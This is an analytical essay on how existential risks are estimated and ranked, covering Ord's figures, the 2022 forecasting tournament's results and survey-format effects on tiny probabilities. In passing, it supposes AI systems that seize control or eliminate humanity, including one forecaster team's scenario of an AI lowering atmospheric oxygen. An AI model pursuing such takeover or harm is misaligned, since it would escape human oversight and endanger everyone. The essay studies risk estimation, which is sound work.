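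Both calculations are simple, but the AI figure depends on an input that is much harder to check. If humanity is 315,000 years old, as fossils from Morocco suggest, the limits on natural risk fall by a little over a third. If someone puts the chance of losing control at 2% instead of 20%, the AI figure falls by nine-tenths, and there is no comparable evidence to show which estimate is right. The nuclear row also multiplies two judgements, a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war and a 2% chance that such a war would end human potential.

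Other people's single figures for existential catastrophe from AI in Aird's database run from 0.05% to 50%. The lowest comes from James Fodor, who was replying to Ord and considered only one way that AI could cause a catastrophe. Fodor put extinction from engineered pandemics at 0.0002%, more than 10,000 times lower than Ord's figure for existential catastrophe from such pandemics, but said that nobody should take either number very seriously. The AI researcher Paul Christiano put the expected loss of future value from failure to align AI at about 10%, then added, "If you asked me a second time you'll get all different numbers."

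Ord's table also doesn't make clear which AI risks its 1 in 10 covers. He wrote mainly about a system that seizes control, but also mentioned deliberate misuse and a gradual handover of power to machines. Aird couldn't tell whether the estimate included the last two. If it didn't, Ord's total risk from AI would be higher than 1 in 10.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

The smallest figures in the table have a different weakness. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

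P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The vertical line means "given that". Suppose a scientific report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader thinks it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, the reader thinks the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. Multiplying those two chances gives one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report, so almost all of the risk comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

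The chance of a serious flaw may be higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. The flaw may lie in the theory, in how researchers apply it to the case, or in the arithmetic. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric units.

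At the 2008 Oxford conference, the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a chance below 1 in 10⁴⁰ (a 1 followed by 40 zeros) that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would cause a black-hole disaster. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) objects that such a number means little when the chance of an error in the estimate is far higher than the stated chance of disaster.

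Ord's estimate of one in a billion for stellar explosions may need the same adjustment as the imaginary report's. Unless he had already allowed for mistakes in the astronomy, the same two 1 in 1,000 guesses would raise it to one in a million, equal to his estimate for asteroids. AI would then be 100,000 times as likely as a stellar explosion to cause an existential catastrophe, instead of 100 million times.

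A second, independent argument can reduce the problem, because both would have to fail. For example, humanity's record of survival limits the risk of extinction from stellar explosions even if the astronomers are wrong. A similar argument applies to colliders, because cosmic rays often collide at much higher energies without causing a catastrophe.

Ord and colleagues agree that, in general, a flawed argument could overstate a risk as easily as understate it. But when the estimate is one in a billion, almost any alternative is higher. An estimate near 10% could be wrong in either direction, and a small chance of a flaw makes little difference to it. In their example, the probability rises from 10% to 10.001%. Ord's AI figure therefore avoids this problem, although the guesses behind it could still be badly wrong.

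### Whether the figures belong in one column

Ord's table lists 1 in 10 for AI and 1 in 1,000,000 for asteroids in the same column, with no indication that astronomers have tracked the asteroids while the AI figure is one person's judgement. Beard and colleagues found this imbalance across the field. In their review of published estimates, 45% of the sources relied at least partly on opinion without direct support from a model, data or formal argument, including every source on AI. For handling of uncertainty, they rate individual opinion "very low" and adapted scientific models "high". Researchers have used such models for asteroids, pandemics and climate change.

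Researchers can disagree even when they have data. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the risk that laboratory research on influenza would start a pandemic. Both came from the same simple model, but they differed by a factor of more than ten million.

Uneven evidence can also distort the order. Suppose ten dangers are equally likely, and specialists understand five of them well and five badly. Their estimates for the first five will be close to the truth, while the others will scatter widely above and below it, so the highest estimate will probably belong to a danger they understand badly. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse. In a simple simulation, *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (titotal, 2026) found that it could inflate the top estimate by a factor of 50,000. The post carries a disclaimer that it is not a rigorous scientific article, and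 the size of the effect depends on the assumed size of the errors. But the top estimate tends to be too high, which is worrying for a table whose top rows have the least evidence.

The philosopher David Thorstad has criticised Ord's figures for climate change and engineered pandemics as too high, according to ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), Thorstad also argues that high estimates tend to weaken the case for reducing the risk. If the danger stayed at 1 in 6 every century, humanity would last only about six centuries on average, so surviving this century would secure a fairly short future. Ord's case is stronger if the danger later falls, as he hopes. He gives humanity about an even chance of avoiding every existential catastrophe and eventually reaching something close to its best possible future.

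The main defence of listing AI and other risks in the same column is that governments and donors have to choose between them anyway. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching it. The engineers had no large statistical trials either, but NASA still had to decide, and doing nothing is also a choice. Beard and colleagues agree that setting priorities requires numbers, but *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* rejects using such forecasts for AI.

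This defence justifies a common scale, but not giving each risk a single number without a confidence level. Beard and colleagues recommend following the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which states how likely something is and, separately, how confident its authors are. A table in that style could list AI at 1 in 10 with low confidence and asteroids at 1 in 1,000,000 with much higher confidence.

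Ranges would also show which parts of the ranking are secure. Fodor's 0.05%, the lowest single figure for AI in Aird's database, is still about four times the strictest limit on all natural extinction risks together. The order of AI and nuclear war is less secure, because estimates for nuclear war run from 0.005% to at least 1% and overlap with those for AI. The ratio between the two risks is even less settled. The AI risk is five times the nuclear risk in the 2008 medians and a hundred times in Ord's estimates.

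## The 2022 forecasting tournament of experts and superforecasters

Ord's table was one person's judgement, and the 2008 figures came from an informal survey at a conference. In 2021 the economist Ezra Karger and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who pioneered the study of superforecasters, looked for a systematic survey of many experts' views on several catastrophic risks. They found none, so they applied for a grant to run their own. The resulting Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran online from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Karger explains how it worked in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024).

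### Recruitment, stages and payments

The organisers recruited the 89 superforecasters through Good Judgment Inc., a forecasting company. These forecasters had either earned the label in a 2015 study or placed near the top of the company's later tournaments. To find experts, the organisers advertised and contacted university departments, research labs and organisations that work on existential risk. About 500 people applied. Analysts used applicants' publications and work history to decide who counted as an expert, and in which field. The organisers accepted 80, including more specialists in AI than in climate change because more of the questions were about AI.

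These experts were not representative of their professions. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that eight of the 14 biorisk experts were graduate students. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which many people see AI as a leading danger to humanity, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Williams expects the biorisk experts to be more worried about extinction than people at an ordinary health security conference would be. But the most worried experts may have been too busy to take part. Three superforecasters told Karger they were staying out because they didn't think the risks were serious, so those who joined may be more worried than superforecasters in general.

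The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. The organisers then formed separate teams of superforecasters and experts, mixing experts from all the fields, and asked everyone to discuss and revise their forecasts. Next they merged the teams, so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other. Finally, each team looked at other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants wrote down their reasons at every stage, producing more than five million words.

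Every participant had to forecast the main risks of catastrophe and extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100. They also each answered a random selection from 45 questions about nearer events, such as how much the most expensive AI training run would cost by 2024.

The organisers set money aside for accuracy bonuses in 2024 and 2030, based on the short-range forecasts. They used a proper scoring rule, under which people do best on average by stating what they really believe. One common rule sets a penalty equal to the square of the error. Under that rule, someone who thinks an event has a 10% chance can expect a penalty of 0.09 for answering 10% and 0.10 for answering 0%. The organisers also rewarded persuasion, with cash prizes for the participants whose comments and explanations their teammates voted most useful.

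Bonuses for accuracy can't work for a question about extinction by 2100, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which paid participants for predicting what the superforecasters and the experts would say. In a separate experiment on short-range questions, Karger's team gave 500 people no reward for accuracy, paid another 500 for accuracy under a proper scoring rule, and paid a third group of 500 for predicting superforecasters' answers. The last two groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the first.

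That is encouraging for reciprocal scoring, but Karger and his colleagues mainly report medians of the participants' own answers, which were unpaid. Hadshar counts the tournament's rewards for accuracy on long-range questions as one of its strengths. The payments may have made people think harder, but nobody earned more by giving an honest figure for extinction.

### Median forecasts by 2100

The table combines figures from Hadshar, Williams, Karger's interview and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*. The expert figures for AI, nuclear weapons and pathogens each come from specialists in that risk, while the expert totals come from all the experts.

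| Cause | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, experts | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.85% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Other natural causes, such as asteroids | 0.05% | – | 0.0043% | 0.004% |
| *Any cause* | *9.05%* | *20%* | *1%* | *6%* |

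The pathogen rows are based on the least evidence. The organisers worried that debating how a virus could kill billions of people would spread dangerous ideas, so they asked these questions only in surveys before and after the tournament. The figures in the table come from the second survey, which seven biorisk experts completed. About 30 AI experts and 13 nuclear experts answered the questions about their own fields.

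The table has no row for climate change. The organisers' call for participants, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, named climate as one of four main topics, but Williams lists only AI, nuclear weapons and biological risks as the human-made dangers in this part of the tournament, so we can't tell from the results whether either group would rank AI above climate change. Climate change came second to nuclear war in YouGov's 2025 polls.

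The two groups almost agreed about the risk of extinction from asteroids and other natural causes. Karger takes this as a sign that experts don't simply give higher numbers for everything, and that the groups agree where past data provide a starting point. But superforecasters and biorisk experts disagreed about natural pandemics despite having such data. Several teams used past epidemics to calculate a 20–24% chance that a natural pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. Most forecasters then lowered that figure, usually because of modern medicine. The superforecasters' median was 3.63% and the biorisk experts' was 8.14%, so they differed by about a factor of two on how much medicine has reduced the risk.

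### How the order depends on the threshold and the date

Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were nearly twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to kill almost everyone. They also thought natural pathogens were slightly more likely than engineered ones to cause a catastrophe, but much less likely to cause extinction.

Dividing each extinction figure by the matching catastrophe figure gives an estimate of how likely forecasters thought a catastrophe was to cause human extinction. For the superforecasters, the result is about 18% for AI, 2% for nuclear weapons, 1% for engineered pathogens and 0.2% for natural ones. These estimates are rough because they use medians and because an extinction could take longer than the five years allowed for a catastrophe.

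The forecasters' written arguments help explain the difference. Forecasters noted that a nuclear war would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere, and that people in the Arctic tundra or on isolated Pacific islands might survive. They disagreed about nuclear winter, the cooling that soot from burning cities could cause, and how well people would adapt to it. An advanced AI, by contrast, might try to eliminate humans as a threat, or destroy something they need to live. One team imagined a system that lowered the oxygen in the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding. Sceptics replied that an AI would have little reason to search every jungle village for survivors, since remote tribes would pose almost no threat to it.

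The date matters as much as the threshold. These are the superforecasters' medians:

| Event | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from nuclear weapons | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

Superforecasters considered nuclear weapons 50 times as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2030 and ten times as likely to cause extinction. They ranked AI first for extinction only in their forecasts for 2050 and later. Specialists gave AI and nuclear weapons the same chance of causing extinction by 2030, 0.02%, but gave nuclear weapons a higher chance of causing a catastrophe, 1% against 0.35% for AI. In their forecasts for 2050, they considered AI more likely than nuclear weapons to cause either outcome.

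Unlike nuclear weapons, the AI systems that worried people did not yet exist. The median superforecaster expected advanced AI in 2060 and the median AI expert in 2046. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AI able to replace human labour, or to transform the world as much, would exist by 2070. On that assumption, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 was 1%, compared with the 0.225% the same people had given for extinction from AI in the tournament. The AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. A reader who expects such systems much sooner than these forecasters did therefore has a reason to rank AI higher than their medians imply.

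The experts ranked AI first for both catastrophe and extinction by 2100. They ranked nuclear weapons second for catastrophe and engineered pathogens second for extinction. The specialists' own extinction figures were 1.01% for all pathogens and 0.55% for nuclear weapons, which doesn't fit Williams's statement that every group considered biological risks the least likely of the human-made dangers to cause extinction. Only seven biorisk experts contributed to the pathogen figure, so the order of these two risks is very uncertain. Ord had also put the risk from engineered pandemics at 33 times that from nuclear war, whereas the superforecasters put the risk from nuclear weapons at seven times that from engineered pathogens.

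Participants did not set their spending priorities by these probabilities alone. The organisers asked them to divide an extra $10,000, and the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share, although superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was more likely. Participants also divided $50 billion in an imaginary world that spent nothing on preventing catastrophes. After the tournament, superforecasters gave the largest share of that money to nuclear risk. Hadshar suggests that they saw AI as underfunded at the time, even if they thought it should receive less money overall than nuclear risk.

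### How much of the extinction risk comes from AI

The median estimate for AI divided by the median for any cause is 0.38 among superforecasters (0.38% out of 1%) and 0.5 among experts (3% out of 6%). The typical superforecaster did not necessarily attribute 38% of the risk to AI, because the ratio of two medians can differ from the median of individual forecasters' ratios.

Suppose three people put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.1%, 0.4% and 1.8%, and the risk of extinction from any cause at 1%, 0.5% and 2%, respectively. Dividing the median for AI (0.4%) by the median for any cause (1%) gives AI a 40% share of the total risk. But the three people attribute 10%, 80% and 90% of their own totals to AI, so the median share is 80%.

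Another problem with the experts' ratio is that the 3% comes from AI specialists and the 6% from experts in every field. An expert on nuclear weapons who gave a high total may have been thinking of nuclear war.

The superforecasters' medians for the five separate causes sum to only 0.47%, less than half of their 1% median for extinction from any cause. Medians don't have to add up, and some people may have been thinking of dangers that had no question of their own. AI's share of the summed risk is 81% for superforecasters and 66% for experts, so the superforecasters seem to attribute more of the risk to AI. The order reverses when the denominator is the forecast for extinction from any cause, so we can't tell from the published medians which group thinks AI dominates the danger more.

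### Experts judging their own fields

In nearly every comparison, specialists gave higher estimates of the risk from their own field than superforecasters did. Specialists' estimates of extinction risk were about eight times as high for AI, seven times as high for nuclear weapons and a hundred times as high for engineered pathogens. The exception was the risk of catastrophe from natural pathogens, which superforecasters rated slightly higher.

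This could be because specialists exaggerate the danger they study, or understand it better, or because experts of all kinds give higher figures than superforecasters. Telling these explanations apart requires forecasts of the same risk from experts in other fields, which the Forecasting Research Institute has published for nuclear weapons.

| Group | People | Nuclear catastrophe by 2100 | Nuclear extinction by 2100 |
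|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear experts | 13 | 8% | 0.55% |
| Experts on existential risk in general | 14–15 | 7.24% | 0.7% |
| Experts in other fields | 44–45 | 8% | 0.19% |
| Superforecasters | 88 | 4% | 0.074% |

Nuclear experts were no more worried about a nuclear catastrophe than experts in other fields. They gave nuclear extinction about three times the probability that those experts did, but experts on existential risk in general gave it a higher probability still. There were only 13 nuclear experts, so one or two different participants could have changed the result. The table is weak evidence that people rate the danger in their own field more highly than others do, and better evidence that experts as a whole were more worried than superforecasters.

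Superforecasters put the chance that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people by 2030 at 4%, and the four nuclear experts who answered put it at 4.5%. The two groups' forecasts differed more on nuclear catastrophe, by a factor of two, and on extinction from nuclear war, by a factor of seven. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the groups may have disagreed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of war.

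The biorisk experts' answers are harder to reconcile. They expected 3.4 biological attacks killing at least 1,000 people by 2050, while superforecasters expected 2. For attacks killing more than 100,000, the experts' median forecast was zero, while the superforecasters expected about 0.19. Yet the experts gave a hundred times the superforecasters' probability of extinction from an engineered pathogen. The questions' dates differ, so the experts may have placed most of the danger after 2050. Williams suggests that people may not have connected their overall estimates to particular routes to disaster, or that the experts may have had in mind routes the questions left out, such as a pathogen released by an AI.

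### Correlated risks and scattered answers

Forecasters tended to give either high or low estimates across all the risks, and the Forecasting Research Institute called their predictions "highly correlated across topics". Karger suggests that some people see the world as fragile and others as resilient, whatever the threat. People may also differ in optimism, or they may believe that the risks are connected, for example because better AI would make it easier to design a pathogen or start a nuclear war. Karger doubts that anyone can use these data to tell a general outlook from a belief in real connections.

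Another possible cause is that people use small numbers differently. One person may write 1% to mean "very unlikely" and another 0.01%, and each would probably do so for every risk on the list. The asteroid estimates are a partial check, because progress in AI would not make a strike more likely. If people who gave high figures for AI also gave high ones for asteroids, a belief that AI causes the other dangers could not fully explain the pattern.

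Seven of 163 participants put the probability of extinction from AI at exactly zero, and ten of 161 did so for extinction from nuclear weapons. Taken literally, a zero means that no evidence could change the person's mind. It also makes it impossible to calculate how many times larger another risk is.

The medians do not show this disagreement. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noted that the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the chance of extinction from any cause was only two to five times the lower end, depending on the group. Another reader explained that these intervals show how precisely the tournament measured each group's median, not how far its members disagreed. If half a group answers between 0.9% and 1.1% and the rest are scattered from zero to 50%, the median can be very stable even though the group has no common view.

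People who were better at predicting other participants' answers gave lower risks. The best fifth of superforecasters on this measure gave a median of 0.088% for extinction from AI by 2100, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. The best fifth of AI experts gave a median of 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts. These low figures deserve more weight if people who are good at predicting others' views are also good at predicting the world. However, the 0.24% median comes from five people. Hadshar also notes that superforecasters did better than experts on this measure only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Superforecasters belong to a small community whose members often discuss forecasts together, so they may just have known their friends' opinions.

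### When the mean and the median disagree

When answers are this scattered, ranking risks by the mean instead of the median can reverse their order. Suppose five forecasters estimate the chance of extinction from AI and from nuclear war.

| Forecaster | AI | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01% | 0.05% |
| B | 0.02% | 0.1% |
| C | 0.05% | 0.2% |
| D | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| E | 20% | 2% |
| *Median* | *0.05%* | *0.2%* |
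| *Mean* | *4.08%* | *0.57%* |

Nuclear war is four times as likely as AI to end humanity by the median estimate, but AI is about seven times as likely as nuclear war by the mean. Four of the five people ranked nuclear war first, and AI has the higher mean only because of E's 20% estimate. If E lowered it to 2%, the mean for AI would fall to 0.48% and nuclear war would lead on both measures.

The tournament's organisers report medians, which protect the result from a typing error or a careless answer. But the median also ignores how worried E is, since it would be 0.05% whether E said 1% or 90% for AI. A government that thought each of the five was equally likely to be right should use the mean, because a one-in-five chance that the risk is 20% already contributes four percentage points, but a government that thought E had misunderstood the question should not. The choice depends on how much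 weight E's answer deserves, so a report of such forecasts is more useful if it includes both the median and the mean, or the full range of answers.

### Why so few people changed their minds

The organisers had hoped that people with different knowledge would move towards each other if they shared their evidence. Median estimates of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 6% to 3% among AI experts. The superforecasters' median moved away from the experts' higher estimates, falling from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap between the groups narrowed from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the ratio of the experts' median to the superforecasters' fell only from 12 to 8.

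Karger puts little weight on even this change. It is statistically significant on a common test, but the test assumes that the forecasts are independent, and the participants were talking to one another and reading the same news. Also, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Karger believes that most of those who left would not have changed their views much, but this can't be confirmed because they left.

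The largest changes came on questions that the teams had not debated. Between the first survey and the last, both groups lowered their estimates of the chance of extinction from natural pathogens about tenfold. Superforecasters did the same for engineered pathogens, while the biorisk experts' estimate rose slightly. These shifts also appear among people who completed both surveys, so dropouts don't explain them. The participants had spent months discussing smaller epidemics and how hard it would be to kill almost everyone, so they may have learned something useful. But a tenfold change suggests that their first answers were not firm beliefs.

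In their 2025 journal article, Karger and colleagues argue that the lack of agreement would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence as ideal reasoners. They think it more likely that participants looked for evidence to support what they already believed, especially about distant dates, when they would not face embarrassment for being wrong. As evidence, they cite the strongest believers in AI risk, who made extreme forecasts only for the long term and overestimated other people's long-range forecasts for AI.

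The first of these facts has another possible explanation. Someone who expects AI to improve slowly at first and then very fast would make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. Karger similarly says in the Rodriguez and Harris interview that the beginning of an exponential curve is hard to tell apart from a flat line. Overestimating how much others agree with you is better evidence of bias, but that evidence concerns only one side, and the superforecasters didn't move towards the experts either.

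Ideal reasoners can also hear the same argument and still disagree widely. Suppose one person puts the risk at 6% and another at 0.5%, and both hear an argument that they consider twice as likely to be convincing if the danger is real. By the standard rule for updating probabilities, the first should move to about 11% and the second to about 1%, which leaves the first estimate about 11 times the second. To agree, they would need much stronger evidence or would have to treat each other's opinions as evidence. Many participants refused to do the latter. Karger recalls an expert who relied on Ord's figures and a superforecaster who dismissed them as the beliefs of "one random philosopher".

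Participants often blamed the format. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, complained that the organisers had spread the discussion over 59 questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes him as wanting to concentrate on a few central points, such as how suddenly AI would pass from human to superhuman ability. Instead, the organisers asked each person to work on at least 15 questions. Another participant recalled spending 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics and waiting more than a week for comments, by which time the reasoning was hard to remember. Each team had about a dozen members, mostly with anonymous usernames, and another participant wondered whether being on a team had made people more stubborn.

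McCluskey also didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, though each participant interacted with only a small share of the others. Many superforecasters thought recent progress in AI was more hype, and McCluskey couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why that might be wrong. If this was typical, the tournament is weaker evidence of what happens when experts and good forecasters exchange their best arguments, because some of those arguments may never have reached the other side.

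Poor discussion is unlikely to fully explain the gap between the groups, since they also disagreed about how AI would affect the world. AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. Both groups expected AI to become very capable this century, but superforecasters were more confident that regulation and caution would keep its effects under control. People form such expectations from a lifetime of watching governments and new technologies, and a few months of written comments may not change them.

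ChatGPT appeared a month after the tournament ended. In May 2023 the organisers asked some of the participants whether they wanted to revise their answers, and most did not, according to Astral Codex Ten. Later events haven't settled the dispute either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on the 38 short-range questions with known answers by mid-2025.

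## How question format and scale affect very small probabilities

The 2022 tournament's organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates, most of them from Britain and the United States, according to Williams. The graduates' median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI, both between the superforecasters' and the experts' medians. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he first thought the team could have just asked random people on the internet.

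The organisers then asked the same group a different kind of question. They listed ten events with known probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). People filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" for each risk.

| | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X", with examples | Size of the fall |
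|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause by 2100 | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold |
| Extinction from AI by 2100 | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold |
| *AI figure divided by total* | *0.4* | *0.5* | – |

With 8 billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction amounts to 160 million expected deaths, and a 1 in 30 million chance to about 270. The first figure would justify enormous spending on prevention, but the second might not justify even a modest public project such as a new road junction.

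The new question greatly changed the probabilities people gave but barely changed the ratio of AI risk to total risk. This is some evidence that people's views about the relative size of risks are steadier than the probabilities they write down. However, the ratio would also be steady, whether or not it was right, if people simply assumed that AI makes up about half of the danger and applied that share to whatever total they had given.

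Asking about asteroids in both formats would help tell these explanations apart. In Ord's table, asteroids and comets account for about one part in 170,000 of the total risk. People who think about each risk separately should give asteroids a very small share, while people who use a rough rule might give them a fifth or a tenth. Researchers could also vary the number of causes on the list to see whether AI's share depends on it, as partition dependence would predict. Karger gives no "1 in X" median for nuclear war, so his figures can't show whether AI and nuclear war stayed in the same order when the format changed.

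### Format, examples and repetition

The second survey differed from the first in at least three ways: people answered in a new format, they saw examples, and they had answered the question before. Any of these could have lowered the estimates.

*Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* reports that people saw the same risk as greater when it was written as "1 in X" than as a percentage, with a difference of about 30 percentage points in perceived risk. Someone who wants to express mild concern might therefore give a smaller probability in the "1 in X" format. But the smallest risk compared was 0.1%, and the difference seemed to shrink as risks became rarer. This effect alone seems unlikely to explain a 600,000-fold fall.

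Very small probabilities are also awkward to write as percentages. One in 30 million, for example, is about 0.0000033%. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) suggests that frequencies may be more useful than percentages for probabilities below 1%, where percentages need decimals. In a July 2018 survey, *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, 395 Americans typed the chance of extinction within 50 years as a percentage. Of these respondents, 34% put it at zero and 19% put it at 1%. Only 5% gave an answer in between, although that range includes every probability from one in a trillion to 1 in 101.

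A commenter on the survey suggested that someone who thinks extinction has a one-in-a-million chance might enter 1% because it feels like the bottom of the scale. Karger gives a similar example from a *New York Times* podcast. As he recalls it, Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she was optimistic about the risk of AI causing human extinction, then put the chance at about 15%.

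The "1 in X" format is a problem because a larger X means a smaller risk. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* advises against comparing figures with different denominators, but ranking risks in this format requires it. Using a common denominator, such as "3 in 100 million" and "7 in 100 million", would avoid this.

A repeat of the survey gives more direct evidence that the examples mattered. Karger's team removed the least likely events from the list, and several people chose the lowest probability still shown. They may have been anchoring on it, as people did on the starting figures in the 1978 experiments, or using it to mean "as unlikely as anything you can name". In the second case they have a view about the risk, but the number comes from the researchers' list. If people choose the lowest probability shown for every risk, the ratios between their estimates move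 towards one.

The effect of repetition is harder to judge. People who get the same question again, with a page of help, may conclude that their first answer was wrong. Medians for extinction can also change enormously when nothing about the question changes. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* describes surveys from 2017 in which Spencer Greenberg asked Americans to choose the probability of extinction within 50 years from a list of 18 options. Two samples of more than 200 people answered identically worded questions. One had a median of 1% and the other a median of 0.00001%, which is 100,000 times lower. (Elsewhere the post gives the lower figure as 0.0001%.)

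A median can fall this far when only a few people answer differently. Suppose 49 of 101 people think extinction is practically impossible and choose 0.00001%, while the other 52 choose 1% or more. The median is at least 1%. If three people move from the second group to the first, the median drops to 0.00001%. The averages in Greenberg's studies stayed between 11% and 18% because the high answers determined them. A 600,000-fold fall in the graduates' median therefore doesn't mean that a typical graduate's estimate fell by that much.

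### An experiment that would separate the causes

Researchers could separate the effect of question format from the effect of examples by randomly assigning people to four groups and asking each person once. The medians in this table are invented.

| Estimated chance of extinction from AI | No examples | Ten examples |
|---|---|---|
| Answer as a percentage | 1 in 50 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Answer as "1 in X" | 1 in 500 | 1 in 5 million |

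In these results, changing only the format lowers the estimate 10-fold, and adding only the examples lowers it 100-fold. If the two effects were independent, together they would lower it 1,000-fold, to 1 in 50,000. The actual estimate is 100 times lower than that, so each change strengthens the other's effect, plausibly because an example such as "1 in 300,000" is easier to use when the answer takes the same form.

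A fifth group could answer the percentage question twice, a few weeks apart and without examples, to measure the effect of repetition. A sixth could see examples only of fairly common events, from 1 in 2 to 1 in 100, to show how closely people's estimates follow the examples. Each group should also estimate several other causes of extinction, since a format might change all the estimates without changing their order or ratios.

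This experiment would show why the answers differ, but not which are closer to the truth. The graduates' second set of answers isn't obviously better. To put extinction at 1 in 15 million, a person has to be almost certain that nuclear war, engineered diseases, AI and every unforeseen danger will leave survivors. Few people have an argument that reliable, for the reasons Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg gave about the probability of flawed arguments. Adding questions about deaths from bee stings or lightning would let researchers see which format brought people closer to the known figures.

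### Whether experts are affected

Neither superforecasters nor experts had answered the second version of the question when Karger spoke in 2024. They may be less affected by it than the graduates were, because many of the experts had formed views about these risks before the tournament and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. But even a much smaller effect would matter. If the second version lowered estimates only a thousandfold, the superforecasters' median for extinction from AI would fall from 0.38% to about 1 in 260,000, and the AI experts' from 3% to about 1 in 33,000.

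Other changes of format affect AI experts' answers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) asked some questions with a fixed probability, such as the year by which an event would have a 50% chance of happening, and others with a fixed date, such as the chance that the event would happen within 25 years. The two kinds of question are logically equivalent, but the experts' answers differed on every prediction the survey covered. The researchers averaged the two sets of answers.

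Experts can also find it hard to express probabilities in their own field. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes medical specialists who had to mark probabilities on a line labelled 0, 0.5 and 1. They disliked the scale and seemed to space their marks to make the line look neat. The researchers instead asked them to imagine 100 patients with a certain form of oesophageal cancer, but the specialists found this hard or even impossible because the disease was so rare in the Netherlands. AI experts would presumably find it at least as hard to imagine 100 worlds with advanced AI.

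Paying people for accuracy doesn't remove errors about small chances. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2025), a study of the American prediction market Kalshi, found that buyers paid too much for unlikely outcomes, since low-priced contracts won too rarely for them to break even. The market's prices were fairly accurate overall, though, and some people may buy long shots for fun.

Superforecasters' records provide little evidence of how they handle the smallest probabilities. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) explain that superforecasting research was meant to help intelligence analysts and needed questions that resolved quickly. Researchers would need millions of a forecaster's one-in-a-million forecasts to check whether they are well calibrated.

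None of this shows that experts would lower their estimates by a particular amount, and comparing existing surveys can't settle that question. Kestin and Soares asked people at a Harvard event to choose from ranges for the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment from AI. The median answer was in the 40–60% range, while AI researchers who typed a number in 2023 had a median of 5%. Kestin and Soares list the response format as one possible reason for the gap, along with a self-selected audience, different wording and more than two years of progress in AI.

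### New ways to ask about tiny probabilities

After the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute made better methods for forecasting low probabilities one of its research aims. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Morris and Forecasting Research Institute, 2023) proposes testing whether top forecasters can distinguish a 0.001% chance from a 0.000001% chance. Forecasters would be paid for accuracy, and some would judge probabilities in simulated worlds where the researchers know the true values. If forecasters can't distinguish the two, some advocates of precaution would treat a catastrophe forecast at 0.000001% as if its probability were 0.001%.

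Stan Pinsent, commenting on the post, thought people were more likely to write 0.001% when they meant 0.000001% than the reverse, because they rarely think about events as unlikely as one in 100 million. If he is right, treating the smaller forecast as the larger one would exaggerate the danger even more.

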